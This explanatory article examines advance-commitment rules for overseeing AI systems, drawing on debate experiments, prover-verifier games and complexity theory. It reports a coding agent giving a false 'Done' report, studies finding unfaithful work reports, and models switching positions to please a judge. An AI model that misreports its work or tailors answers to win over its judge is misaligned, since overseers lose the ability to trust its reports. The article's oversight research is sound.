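# Requiring AI Systems to Commit in Advance: When It Improves Oversight and When It Backfires

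## What it means to make an AI commit in advance

A commitment requirement is a rule that an AI system must settle on an answer, argument, prediction or plan before a set moment, and someone later judges the system against it. The rule is meant to stop the system from changing its position to fit whatever its supervisor has just found out. Researchers and developers have tried versions of it in debates between AI models, in studies of the reasoning that models write down, in forecasting, and in the supervision of AI agents that write software. Sometimes it makes supervision more accurate, but it can also change nothing or do harm, for instance by making a system answer before it has worked the problem out.

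Coding agents, which edit files and run commands on their own, show why an overseer might want such a rule. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which a developer wanted an agent to update a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a shared project. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed the result to a branch and reported "Done". But the pull request drew on a branch in a contributor's own copy of the project, and the agent had pushed to a new branch in the main one. The developer caught the mistake because the pull request still showed conflicts.

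The tests and the push were real, but they didn't show that the agent had done what the developer asked. Suppose the agent had been required to write beforehand, "Done means that this pull request contains the merged changes and shows no conflicts." The 225 passing tests would then have been little evidence that the task was done, and a look at the pull request would have shown whether it was.

Cases like this are common. Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions and found that inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the problems developers objected to, even as the overall rate of problems fell. Neither figure measures how many bad reports a prior commitment would have prevented. In about a fifth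 of the 339 disputed claims that Yang and colleagues classified, the code failed under a condition the report had covered. The claim would still have met a definition of success that left out that condition.

### The four parts of the requirement

In *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026), Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic describes a working version of the rule. One agent running on Anthropic's Claude models built an application in stages called sprints, and a second agent, the evaluator, tested it. Before writing code for each sprint, the builder proposed what it would build and how to verify success. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two negotiated until they agreed on a "sprint contract". One contract, for the level editor of a game-making program, contained 27 criteria.

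Anyone who writes a commitment requirement has to decide what the AI must commit to, when the commitment becomes binding, who can see it, and what happens if the AI breaks it.

An AI commits in advance only if it makes the statement itself. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that build browser games, a separate agent writes the acceptance criteria before any game exists. This defines success in advance, but the builder has only received a specification, not made a commitment. A commitment also has to be specific, because vagueness is the main way out of it. A builder that promises "the level editor will work" can claim success after almost any outcome, which is much harder if it has committed to 27 testable criteria.

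The AI should commit before it sees the information that would let it adapt its commitment. For the sprint contract, this means before anyone writes code, because a builder with finished code may define success as something the code already achieves. The commitment should also be binding, meaning that nobody can change it unnoticed after the AI has made it. A contract is not binding if the builder can quietly edit the file that contains it.

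Both of Rajasekaran's agents could read the contract, which suits two agents working on the same product. In other cases, an overseer may prefer a sealed commitment, whose content stays hidden from some or all parties until a set time. For example, if two models review the same code and their verdicts stay sealed until both have submitted, neither can copy the other.

Rajasekaran's evaluator responded to broken commitments by filing a bug against anything that diverged from the contract, and when a sprint failed, the builder received detailed feedback and went back to work. In other settings, the consequence may be a lost debate, a lower score or a human review. The rule should also allow honest changes of mind. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses how a person can test a model's claim through a series of checks. In its protocol, the claim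 stays the same throughout a review, and revising it starts a new review. The model may correct itself, but the checks it has already passed no longer count.

Rajasekaran later dropped the sprints, and the contracts with them, because a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, could build coherently for over two hours without them. The evaluator was kept for a check at the end. A requirement that helps one model may therefore be unnecessary for a later one.

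### Judges, debates and adaptive systems

Much of the research on commitment belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker judge can supervise a more capable AI system. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two standard definitions of scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as using limited human oversight effectively, which treats the problem as a shortage of time. For Bowman and colleagues (2022), the problem was a shortage of ability, because they defined it as supervising systems that may outperform us at the task. A commitment might ease either shortage. *Comprehension Audits* also notes that there is no documented case of a leading AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production, so most of the evidence comes from research settings.

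The judge is the person or weaker model that decides whether to accept an AI's answer. Judges have biases, and a capable system may learn to exploit them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls this "judge hacking".

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a debate in which two AI systems receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks a winner. Each system tries only to win. The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and the paper treats whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question.

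In consultancy, a single AI argues for an answer while a judge questions it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a baseline for debate and gave the consultant the wrong answer to defend half the time, as a worst case of a system that has learned to sound truthful. Zhang and colleagues point out that anyone who asks a chatbot a question and then quizzes it about the reply is in roughly the judge's position. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) adds "open" versions of both debate and consultancy, in which a system argues for the answer it would itself have picked. This difference matters for commitment because an assigned answer is also fixed, but by the experimenter rather than the AI.

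Many models also write a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before the final answer. An overseer would like to read it as a record of how the model reached that answer. Faithfulness is how accurately the text reflects what produced the answer, and it varies.

Finally, a system is adaptive when it can choose its next statement based on what has happened so far. An example from Zhang and colleagues illustrates how much this freedom matters. A model proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement the schedule must meet, draws requirements at random and checks each one against the records. If the schedule breaks one requirement out of J, a single draw exposes the fault with probability 1/J, whatever the model says in its defence. With 20 requirements, ten independent draws expose the fault with probability 1 − (19/20)^10, or about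 40%.

Those odds hold only if the schedule stays fixed. If the model may submit a new schedule after each draw, it can always move the conflict away from the requirement being tested, and the conflict will never be found. A model whose schedule has no conflicts loses nothing by keeping it fixed.

### What an AI can fix

A model commits to an *answer* when, for example, it must name the cause of a crash before a second model argues for a different cause. Committing to an answer is the second step of debate as Irving and colleagues describe it, and they write that it means a liar "cannot adapt the lie based on moves already played". Answers are short and easy to record, but the judge may have no independent way of knowing which one is right.

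Two debaters commit to an *argument* when they submit their opening statements simultaneously, without having read each other's. Michael and colleagues ran the first round of their debates this way and let the speakers take turns afterwards. Kenton and colleagues distinguish simultaneous turns from sequential ones, in which the second speaker has read what the first has just argued. In a simultaneous round, neither side can tailor its case to the other's latest statement or answer it until the next round.

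An agent that puts the probability of a clean restart at 90%, before it restarts the server, has fixed a *prediction*. Here events do the judging, and the overseer need not understand how the agent arrived at its number. Someone does have to write resolution criteria, the test that decides whether the prediction came true. (Does a restart with three warnings count as clean?)

The fourth kind is a *plan*. Before changing anything, an agent lists the files it will change and the checks it will run. *Waypoint* (2026) reports on developers who reviewed and accepted such plans before coding agents carried them out unattended. Scientists do something similar when they preregister a study, recording their hypotheses and methods of analysis before they see the data. An overseer can compare the plan with the work to see what the agent left out. But if the agent faithfully follows a bad plan, comparing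 the two won't reveal the problem.

### Imposed, internal and volunteered commitments

The word "commitment" has two other uses in AI research, and both can mislead someone who is designing a rule.

One kind of commitment is internal, meaning that the model's answer is already settled, whether or not the model has written it down. No overseer requests or enforces this kind of commitment. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for an answer determined before the model's chain of thought begins. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) defines "action commitment" as the earliest point in the reasoning after which the model's preferred action no longer changes.

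An overseer's deadline can therefore come before or after the model settles on an answer. If it comes after, the model writes down an answer it was going to give anyway. If it comes before, the deadline may extract a guess, and the model may then stick to it. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, use the term "premature commitment" only for early settling that prevents useful revision. They also warn that a settled model can be wrong, since an agent can be consistent across repeated runs and wrong in all of them.

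The other use concerns promises that a model volunteers. A chatbot that says "I will remind you tomorrow" has chosen the content, wording and date, but may have no way to act tomorrow. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call a promise empty when nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry it out. A checker who knows the agent's configuration can catch an empty promise from a single turn, because it is already empty when the agent makes it. Finding a broken promise, which the agent could have kept, requires a record of what happened later.

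Their formal definition, which draws on earlier work on agents, gives a commitment six parts: a debtor, a creditor, an action, a condition that triggers it, a time window, and the terms of release. It doesn't include a lock, a rule about who may see the promise, or a penalty, so an overseer has to supply these. The idea of an empty promise still applies to imposed commitments. If an overseer demands a plan and the agent writes that it will watch the build overnight, the plan is worthless unless something will restart the agent during the night.

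### Whom the rule constrains

A commitment requirement should constrain a wrong or dishonest system more than a right and honest one. A rule that makes every statement harder to defend makes the judge more suspicious, but not necessarily more accurate.

A little arithmetic shows how demanding the test is. Let p be the share of cases in which the system's statement is right. The judge accepts right statements with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, so the judge decides correctly in a share of cases equal to

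p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b).

Suppose the rule lowers a by Δa and b by Δb. Accuracy rises only if (1 − p)·Δb is greater than p·Δa. If the system is right half the time, b (for wrong statements) has to fall by more than a (for right ones). If it is right nine times in ten, b has to fall by more than nine times as much as a. This condition weighs both kinds of error equally. An overseer who considers accepting a wrong answer much worse than losing a right one can tolerate a smaller drop in b relative to the drop in a. The condition also assumes that p stays fixed, but requiring commitment too early can lower p because the system commits to worse answers.

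The conference schedule is close to the ideal case, since Δa is zero there. Most cases are less clean, as an example from Irving and colleagues shows. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about the best place for a holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, she should lose, even if Hawaii is the best of the three, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. Irving and colleagues accept this because they are interested in the end of training, when both debaters open with the best arguments available. They concede that the rule would be unnatural between people who learn from each other as they talk. A debater that has not reached that point will sometimes think of Hawaii late and in good faith, and it will lose just as a liar who had run out of arguments for Alaska would.

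## Deciding whether a commitment will help: who is bound, and in what order

Whether a commitment requirement hurts liars more than honest systems depends on how much each gains from hearing the other side first. A very small game illustrates this.

### One lie against every reply

Suppose a liar and an honest debater argue before a judge. If the liar can adapt, it hears the honest move before choosing its lie, so it always wins if it has a lie that beats each honest move, even if that takes a different lie each time. If it must commit first, it needs a single lie that beats every honest move. Many liars can win only by adapting, and those are the liars a commitment requirement can catch.

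Suppose a faulty update has crashed a server, and the liar has two stories meant to make the judge blame something else. Each log disproves one story and is irrelevant to the other. The judge has time to read only one log, and the honest debater chooses which.

| | Honest move 1: show the network log | Honest move 2: show the memory log |
|---|---|---|
| Lie 1: the server ran out of memory | Liar wins | Honest debater wins |
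| Lie 2: the network failed | Honest debater wins | Liar wins |

If the liar learns which log the honest debater will show before choosing a story, it picks the story that log doesn't refute and wins every time. If the liar has to tell its story first, the honest debater shows the log that refutes it and wins every time. If they choose at the same time, neither can do better than pick at random, and the honest debater wins half the time.

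If the honest debater must commit first, by naming the log before the liar speaks, the liar picks the other story and wins every time. The honest debater's chance of winning is therefore one half in simultaneous play, one if the liar commits first, and zero if the honest debater does. In this game, the debater who commits first loses whether or not it is telling the truth.

This is awkward for an overseer who doesn't know which debater is lying. If a coin toss decides who commits first, the honest debater wins half the time, the same as in simultaneous play. But with ten stories and ten logs, each refuting one story, an honest debater that has to choose blind picks the right log one time in ten, so the coin toss is much better. If each log instead refuted all but one of the stories, choosing blind would succeed nine times in ten, and the coin toss would be much worse.

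An overseer can do better than chance by having both debaters name a cause of the crash before either chooses a log to show against the other. The liar can then no longer change its story. The honest debater wins every time because neither log refutes its claim that the update caused the crash, and it can tell which log refutes the lie. If it can't tell, it is back to picking a log at random.

The order makes no difference when the liar has a lie that no log can expose, because the liar wins with or without committing to it. It also makes no difference when one log would expose every lie, because the liar loses even if they can adapt their lie to that log.

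### A proof too long to read

Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory computers need to solve them, has a much larger version of this result. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited time tosses coins to decide what to ask a prover that has unlimited computing power and may lie. If a claim is true, some prover must be able to convince the verifier, but if it is false, no prover may have more than a tiny chance of doing so.

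With one prover that adapts its answers, the verifier can check exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve, given unlimited time, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. A typical example is working out which player can force a win in a game of limited length.

Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* that a verifier questioning two provers that can't communicate can check exactly the problems in NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time). In these problems, every "yes" has a proof that a computer could check in exponential time. That proof may be exponentially long, perhaps 2^100 lines for a 100-bit question, so the verifier can't read it all and can only ask about a few lines.

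A verifier also reaches NEXP if it can consult an oracle, a fixed table with an answer to every possible question. A lone prover can adapt each answer to the earlier questions, but the table can't. Babai and colleagues write that this "seemingly slight difference accounts for the apparently huge increase in power". Having to answer from a table doesn't put an honest prover at a disadvantage, because the true answers don't depend on the order of the questions.

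Two separated provers can replace the table. The verifier asks the first prover all its questions, then picks one at random and asks the second prover. The second prover hears only that question, so its answer can't depend on the other questions. If the first prover gives answers that no fixed table would give, at least one must differ from the answer the second would give. With 20 questions and one such mismatch in each round, the verifier has about a 99.4% chance of catching the first prover within 100 rounds.

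Fixing the table isn't enough, because random checks can miss a small lie. If one entry in a million is false, 100 random checks will find it once in 10,000 tries. Babai and colleagues solve this by having the verifier test that the table holds the values of a low-degree polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d, evaluated on a grid with N values for each variable, agree on at most a fraction d/N of the points. With d = 100 and N = 10,000, a false polynomial differs from the true one on at least 99% of the grid, so a few random checks expose it. A plan or an argument in English has no such encoding, so one false line stays hidden unless somebody knows where to look.

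Every problem in PSPACE is also in NEXP. Complexity theorists widely believe that NEXP is larger, but nobody had proved it when Babai and colleagues wrote, which is why they said "apparently". They could prove that two provers let a verifier check some problems that no fast algorithm solves, but nobody had proved even that for a single prover.

### Debaters in place of provers

Debate replaces the special encoding with an opponent that looks for the flaw. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) lists ordinary debate at PSPACE and two separated provers at NEXP. Cross-examination raises debate to NEXP as well. A debater questions a copy of its opponent that hasn't seen the later part of the debate, so the copy can't adjust its answers to fit it. A dishonest debater must then either answer consistently, as if it had written out its whole argument beforehand, or contradict itself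 in front of the judge.

The proof assumes that the debaters play perfectly, so the honest one can find a single false entry in an exponentially long record and lead the judge to it. A real debater may be sure that a 1,000-step argument is wrong without knowing which step has failed. If it has to guess and the judge checks only one step, it finds the error on average once in 1,000 debates, so committing the dishonest debater to every step makes hardly any difference.

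Hammond and Adam-Day also tested several of these protocols with language models from 2024. GPT-4o acted as the prover, and the weaker GPT-4o mini had to decide whether a program met its specification or contained a subtle planted bug. Protocols with one prover and with two separated provers both raised accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone, so the second prover added little on average. It did help with the hardest programs, as the two-prover verifier got the fewest programs wrong in all ten attempts. A second task was to tell whether two small graphs have the same structure. A verifier with one prover learned to recognise matching graphs almost perfectly, while two provers brought no gain. A simple line of questioning works for this task with one prover but is harder to learn with two. The theoretical advantage of separated provers is therefore useful only if the verifier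 learns what to ask.

### When the second speaker should be free to reply

Having both sides speak at once can be an overseer's worst choice, even if liars benefit from adapting to what the other side says. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, give an example in which two people argue over which of two television channels is better. There are five expert reports, one for each weekday, and each favours one channel. The debaters have read all five. A listener who has read none wants to pick the channel that won on most days but has time for only two reports. The debaters can't forge reports, and each shows only those that favour their own channel.

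Each of the five reports can favor either side, so there are 32 possible cases. For each procedure, Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the decision rule under which the listener makes the fewest wrong decisions.

| Procedure | Wrong decisions in 32 cases, under the best rule |
|---|---|
| One debater shows two reports | 4 |
| Both debaters show one report at the same time | 5 |
| One debater shows a report, then the other replies | 3 |

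When only one debater speaks, the listener's best rule is to accept two favourable reports from Monday to Wednesday, or favourable reports from both Thursday and Friday. A debater with three days in its favour always has such a pair. The listener errs only when the debater has exactly two favourable days and both fall in the same group, which can happen in four ways.

Allowing a reply works better because the reply gives the listener information about two days. Under the best rule for that procedure, a debater who opens with Monday's report wins unless the other answers with Tuesday's. If the other answers with Wednesday's, the listener learns what that report found and can also infer that Tuesday's favored the first debater. The listener can't infer this in a simultaneous debate, because the second debater doesn't know that the first has chosen Monday's report.

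In the server example, the liar avoided being caught by hearing the other side first. Here the second speaker can't invent anything, because it must produce a real report, and the listener has decided beforehand which reports count as an answer. The first speaker has already committed, so moving from simultaneous to sequential speech gives more freedom only to the debater whose task is to refute.

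Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a procedure that never produces a wrong decision. The first debater names three days that it claims favored its side, and the second wins if it can show that one of them did not. If at least three days favored the first debater, it names three of them and wins. If fewer did, it has to include a false one, and the second debater wins by showing the report for that day. The first debater may lie in this version, but only about particular days, so a single report is enough to expose it.

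The counts of four, five and three hold only if the listener follows the best rule, which can be odd to state in ordinary language. Glazer and Rubinstein consider a simpler rule for a similar debate about five cities, in which the second speaker must answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one from outside the Far East. That rule leads to seven wrong decisions, more than with a single speaker. They also consider a listener who makes up its own mind after hearing both sides. The best rule can still emerge, but so can another pattern of behaviour, which they call "particularly natural" and which leads to seven mistakes.

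### Binding the judge

*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) shows that under certain conditions the judge gains nothing by announcing in advance how it will treat each kind of evidence, even though the result above suggests that the judge should commit as well.

In their example, a professor negotiates a salary with a dean who wants to pay what the professor is worth. Half of all professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30. Professors can hide evidence but can't forge it. If the dean sets the salary after hearing from the professor, those with good evidence show it and receive 90. Those with bad evidence hide it, so the dean can't distinguish them from those who have none and pays everyone in the two groups their average value, (0.5 × 60 + 0.25 × 30)/0.75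 = 50.

Suppose the dean instead announces a pay scale in advance. To get professors to reveal bad evidence, the dean would have to pay more for bad evidence than for none, even though professors with bad evidence are worth less. That would move salaries further from what professors are worth, so the best scale still pays 90 and 50.

The equivalence requires that the agent can withhold evidence but not fake it, wants the highest reward whatever it knows, and slightly prefers telling the whole truth when its reward would be the same either way. Hart and colleagues note that commitment can help the judge when the agent's preferences depend on its private information. The judge must also be free to fine-tune the reward. Jiang (2020), in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*, shows that the kind of equilibrium Hart and colleagues rely on may not exist when the judge has only a limited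 set of actions. Many overseers have this limitation because they can only accept or reject an answer.

People don't quite behave as the model predicts, either. In *Evidence Games: Lying Aversion and Commitment*, Osun and Ozbay ran an experiment with a simple evidence game and found that a judge who committed in advance evaluated the other party more accurately. They attribute this to an aversion to lying. Some people will disclose bad evidence even when it lowers their reward, and a judge can design a pay scale that takes them into account. An overseer can't assume that a trained model shares this aversion, so the experiment is weak evidence that commitment would bring the same benefit with AI systems.

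### Who should move first in training

During training, an AI system and its checker adapt to each other over many cases, and each fixes a strategy, meaning a way of responding to any case that comes up. Game theorists call the party that fixes its strategy first the leader and the party that responds to it the follower.

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied which order of choosing strategies leads to reliable checking. Their prover earns a reward when the verifier answers "yes", whatever the truth, and the verifier earns one for being right. They compared eight arrangements, which differ in who chooses a strategy first and in when the players see the problem. Only two guarantee a sound result at equilibrium, and in both the verifier chooses first, before it has seen the problem.

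The other orders do not reliably produce good checking. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to any pattern in its messages, so the prover does best by sending uninformative messages, a strategy Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone". If the verifier sees the problem before choosing a strategy, it can choose one that always gives the right answer to that problem and checks nothing. If both choose at once, before seeing the problem, the verifier may check well or ignore the prover, and both outcomes are stable.

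They also trained small networks to find the colour of a plus sign in an image. The verifier could look at only part of the image, and the prover sent it messages about where to look. The researchers then froze the verifier and optimised the prover's messages to fool it. The verifier's "yes" answers were still right 99% of the time. A verifier trained with a cooperative prover was never right under the same attack. The researchers varied whether the prover tried to mislead the verifier during training but didn't vary the order of moves, so the result supports training against an adversary more directly than it supports letting the verifier lead.

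In most later theory, the verifier still commits first. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) proves a similar guarantee for a game with one helpful and one "sneaky" prover, and *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) extends it to cases where the underlying solution may be wrong. Hammond and Adam-Day show that the original guarantee fails without Anil and colleagues' restrictions on the players' strategies. They restore it by scoring both players on their worst cases, again with the verifier committing first. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the prover commits first because the method for constructing the second player's strategy works only once the prover's strategy is fixed.

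The verifier can lead in training even if the AI commits first in each case. For instance, the conference organizer can announce in advance that they will draw ten requirements at random, then wait for the model's schedule before drawing them. The overseer should therefore fix the checking method first and keep the particular checks unpredictable until the AI has committed.

### Conditions for binding the AI

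Making the AI commit in advance should help when a lie would pass a check only if the AI could adapt it to that check, while a true answer would pass unchanged. A rival debater, a random test or a human with the right log must also be able to find the lie's weak point once the AI has committed to it.

Requiring commitment is likely to hurt oversight when an honest system has to choose its evidence before it knows which lie it will face, or when the rule stops an honest critic from replying to what it has just heard. It also puts an honest system at a disadvantage if the system has to commit before it has worked out the answer. The requirement will not help or hurt much if a lie passes every available check.

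The better the checker, the more harm to honest systems an overseer can accept. The AI in the earlier calculation is right nine times in ten. If adaptive lies always escape and a checker catches 45% of committed ones, the requirement improves accuracy only when it lowers the judge's acceptance rate for right statements by less than five percentage points. That limit is a ninth of 45 because the AI makes nine right statements for every wrong one.

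## Fixing the answer before a debate

The smallest commitment an overseer can require in a debate is the answer each side will defend. In a 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues measured the value of this rule using a game simple enough for a computer to play well with or without it.

### The digit game

Two players see a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard dataset of such images. The judge, a small neural network, doesn't see it. The players take turns revealing one pixel each until four or six are showing, and the judge scores all ten digits by how well they fit those pixels. One player always argues for the true digit and the other always lies. Neither can misreport a pixel, so the liar can only mislead by choosing which pixels to reveal.

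With the rule on, the liar names a false digit before anyone reveals a pixel, and it wins only if the judge scores that digit above the true one. With the rule off, the liar names nothing and wins if the judge scores any of the nine wrong digits highest. The judge now chooses among ten digits instead of two, but it errs exactly when some wrong digit outscores the true one. The two versions therefore differ only in when the liar has to settle on that digit and whether the honest player knows which digit to argue against.

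| Pixels revealed | First to move | Honest player wins, lie left open | Honest player wins, lie named in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar name its digit in advance helped the honest player more than two extra pixels did. The honest player won 85.2% of games with four pixels when the liar had committed to a digit, and 74.4% with six pixels when it had not. Commitment also made the order of moves matter much less, because the liar could no longer adapt. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest player did 17.4 percentage points better when the liar moved first, but the difference was 2.9 points once the liar had committed.

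Irving and colleagues let the liar try every possible lie. They played nine games on each image, one for each wrong digit, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine succeeded. The players chose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many possible continuations (10,000 before each move here) and sometimes misses the best one. Nine attempts give the liar more chances to benefit from such mistakes. An honest player that should win every game but mistakenly loses one in a hundred would lose about 9% of the images. To reduce this noise, Irving and colleagues averaged three games with different random seeds for each lie. Without the averaging, the honest player's win rates are 83.8% with four pixels and 87.7% with six, so averaging raises them by little more than a percentage point.

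The paper's headline comparison, however, is between debate and a baseline in which the judge sees randomly chosen pixels. In that baseline, the judge named the right digit 48.2% of the time with four pixels and 59.4% with six, and Irving and colleagues report that debate raised these figures to 85.2% and 88.9%. But the baseline judge chooses among ten digits, while the judge in the debate with a named lie chooses between two and sees pixels that the players selected. The gap therefore mixes the effect of commitment with the effects of informed players and an easier question. The gains of 25.5 and 14.5 points between the two debate conditions are the relevant ones for deciding whether to require commitment.

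The lies that still worked were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 was especially easy. Irving and colleagues think this is because players could reveal only pixels with ink. The rules kept an honest player from refuting an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. Making a liar commit to an answer in advance doesn't help if the honest player can't show the evidence against it.

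The digit game favors the rule in two other ways. The honest player always knows the true digit, so it loses nothing by committing. And a liar that has said "8" can't later claim it meant something closer to a 5.

### Holding a debater to a sentence

A model that defends a sentence has more room to shift its position. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes a precaution against this. Each debater, a copy of Claude Opus 4.5, had to defend one of two statements about a little-known technology. The researchers expected that models trained to be truthful might drift towards a shared position and say the same thing in different words, so they also required each debater to argue in line with a broader stance. For instance, one false statement was that US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s amounted to exploratory research. Its defender had to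 argue consistently with the view that supersonic aircraft have never existed.

Holding a debater to a broader stance makes its committed answer harder to weaken, because it can't quietly concede the main point and still defend the wording. In the experiment, debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The researchers imposed the broader stance in both protocols, so the experiment didn't measure how much it contributed to the gain. An overseer can still apply the idea easily by asking each debater what else would have to be true if its answer is right.

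### Assigned and chosen answers

Researchers assigned the answers in both of these experiments, so they knew who was lying. In practice, an AI system usually picks its own answer, and when that answer is wrong, the system believes it or has some reason to give it.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared the two arrangements on nine sets of questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones such as GPT-3.5. When the researchers assigned answers, debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy on every type of task. But consultancy was easy to beat because half the consultants had to defend a wrong answer.

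For the open versions, the researchers reused existing conversations. They asked the model each question directly and kept the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched its reply. In the debates, the side defending the model's reply became the "protagonist", and its opponent had to argue for the other answer whether or not the protagonist was right. The model picked the right answer on 88% of questions about an article that the judge couldn't read, 84% of questions without an article, and 71% of questions involving images.

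In open consultancy, the judge was about equally convinced whether the model had chosen the right or wrong answer. The judge's accuracy was high when the model was right and low when the model was wrong, as would be expected of a judge that mostly accepts what it hears. Compared with open consultancy, open debate made the judge slightly less accurate when the protagonist was right and much more accurate when the protagonist was wrong.

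Whether that trade-off improves overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. By the accuracy condition given earlier, if the AI is right 88% of the time, the judge must gain more than 7 points on wrong answers for each point lost on right ones. If the AI is right 71% of the time, the judge must gain about 2.5. Overall accuracy was higher in open consultancy than in open debate on the questions with an article. On the other questions, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both protocols, and the weaker judges were less accurate in debate. Kenton and colleagues still consider open debate the better source of training signals, because a judge that endorses the model's own errors will reinforce them.

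They also found that consultants were more successful with wrong answers they had chosen than with wrong answers the researchers had assigned. They attribute this to models making mistakes mostly on hard questions, where the judge is also weak, whereas assigned wrong answers fall on easy and hard questions alike. An overseer who tests a commitment requirement with assigned wrong answers will probably overestimate how many real errors it catches.

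All these models are now several generations old, and later work revises the earlier findings in one important respect. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), both sides choose their positions. One model, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. A critic reads it and decides whether to agree, and neither may change position during the debate. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the same proposer argues without a critic. The paper scores judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by accepting every answer.

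| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in judge's score from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Visual logic puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Visual logic puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (no clear effect) |
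| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (no clear effect) |

In the three pairings that improved, judges accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected right ones at roughly the same rate as before. This tradeoff is much better than the one in 2024, probably because the critic is allowed to agree with a solution. Kenton and colleagues' second debater had to attack right answers as well as wrong ones, and they had suggested that letting both debaters choose freely might help.

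In both failures, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for both weaknesses before relying on debate, but caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

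Consultancy and debate both fix the proposer's solution, so these results measure the value of having someone argue against a committed answer. They suggest holding the proposer to its solution while leaving the critic free to accept it.

### Lock the answer before describing the judge

An AI that chooses its own answer can choose one to please the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models each question several times, in different wordings, and kept the 145 on which every model held a steady position. They treated each model's position as its prior belief.

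Each model then had to choose which side to defend. In one condition, the prompt described a judge who was likely to disagree with the model. For example, a model that put duty above revenge might be told that the judge was vindictive and drawn to vigilante justice. When given such a description, models frequently switched from their earlier position to the one the judge would prefer, but they rarely switched without it (p < 0.0001 in both debate and consultancy). The judge that actually decided was a model instructed to be objective, so the description alone caused the difference.

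The goal stated in the prompt was also to convince the judge, so switching sides was a sensible strategy. Switching is still a problem for an overseer, who wants the answer the model would give to anybody.

The remedy is to ask for the answer as an ordinary question, record it, and only then say who will judge it. The debate should probably also go unmentioned until the answer is recorded, because the format also influenced which answer the models chose. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when they expected no opponent, and the two OpenAI models switched more often when they expected one. Carro and colleagues didn't compare locked answers with unlocked ones, but their condition without a description of the judge comes close to what this rule would produce.

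Holding a model to its own view may also make it a better debater. All four models were more persuasive when they defended their prior belief than when they argued against it. But part of this advantage may come from the judge, which picked the same side in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, whoever was arguing. If it shared the debaters' moral views, it would have favoured those positions anyway. A second model, which compared single arguments without knowing what the writers believed, preferred the ones that went against the writer's belief, rating them clearer and more relevant. A judge who goes by how well an argument is presented could therefore reward a debater for arguing against what it believes.

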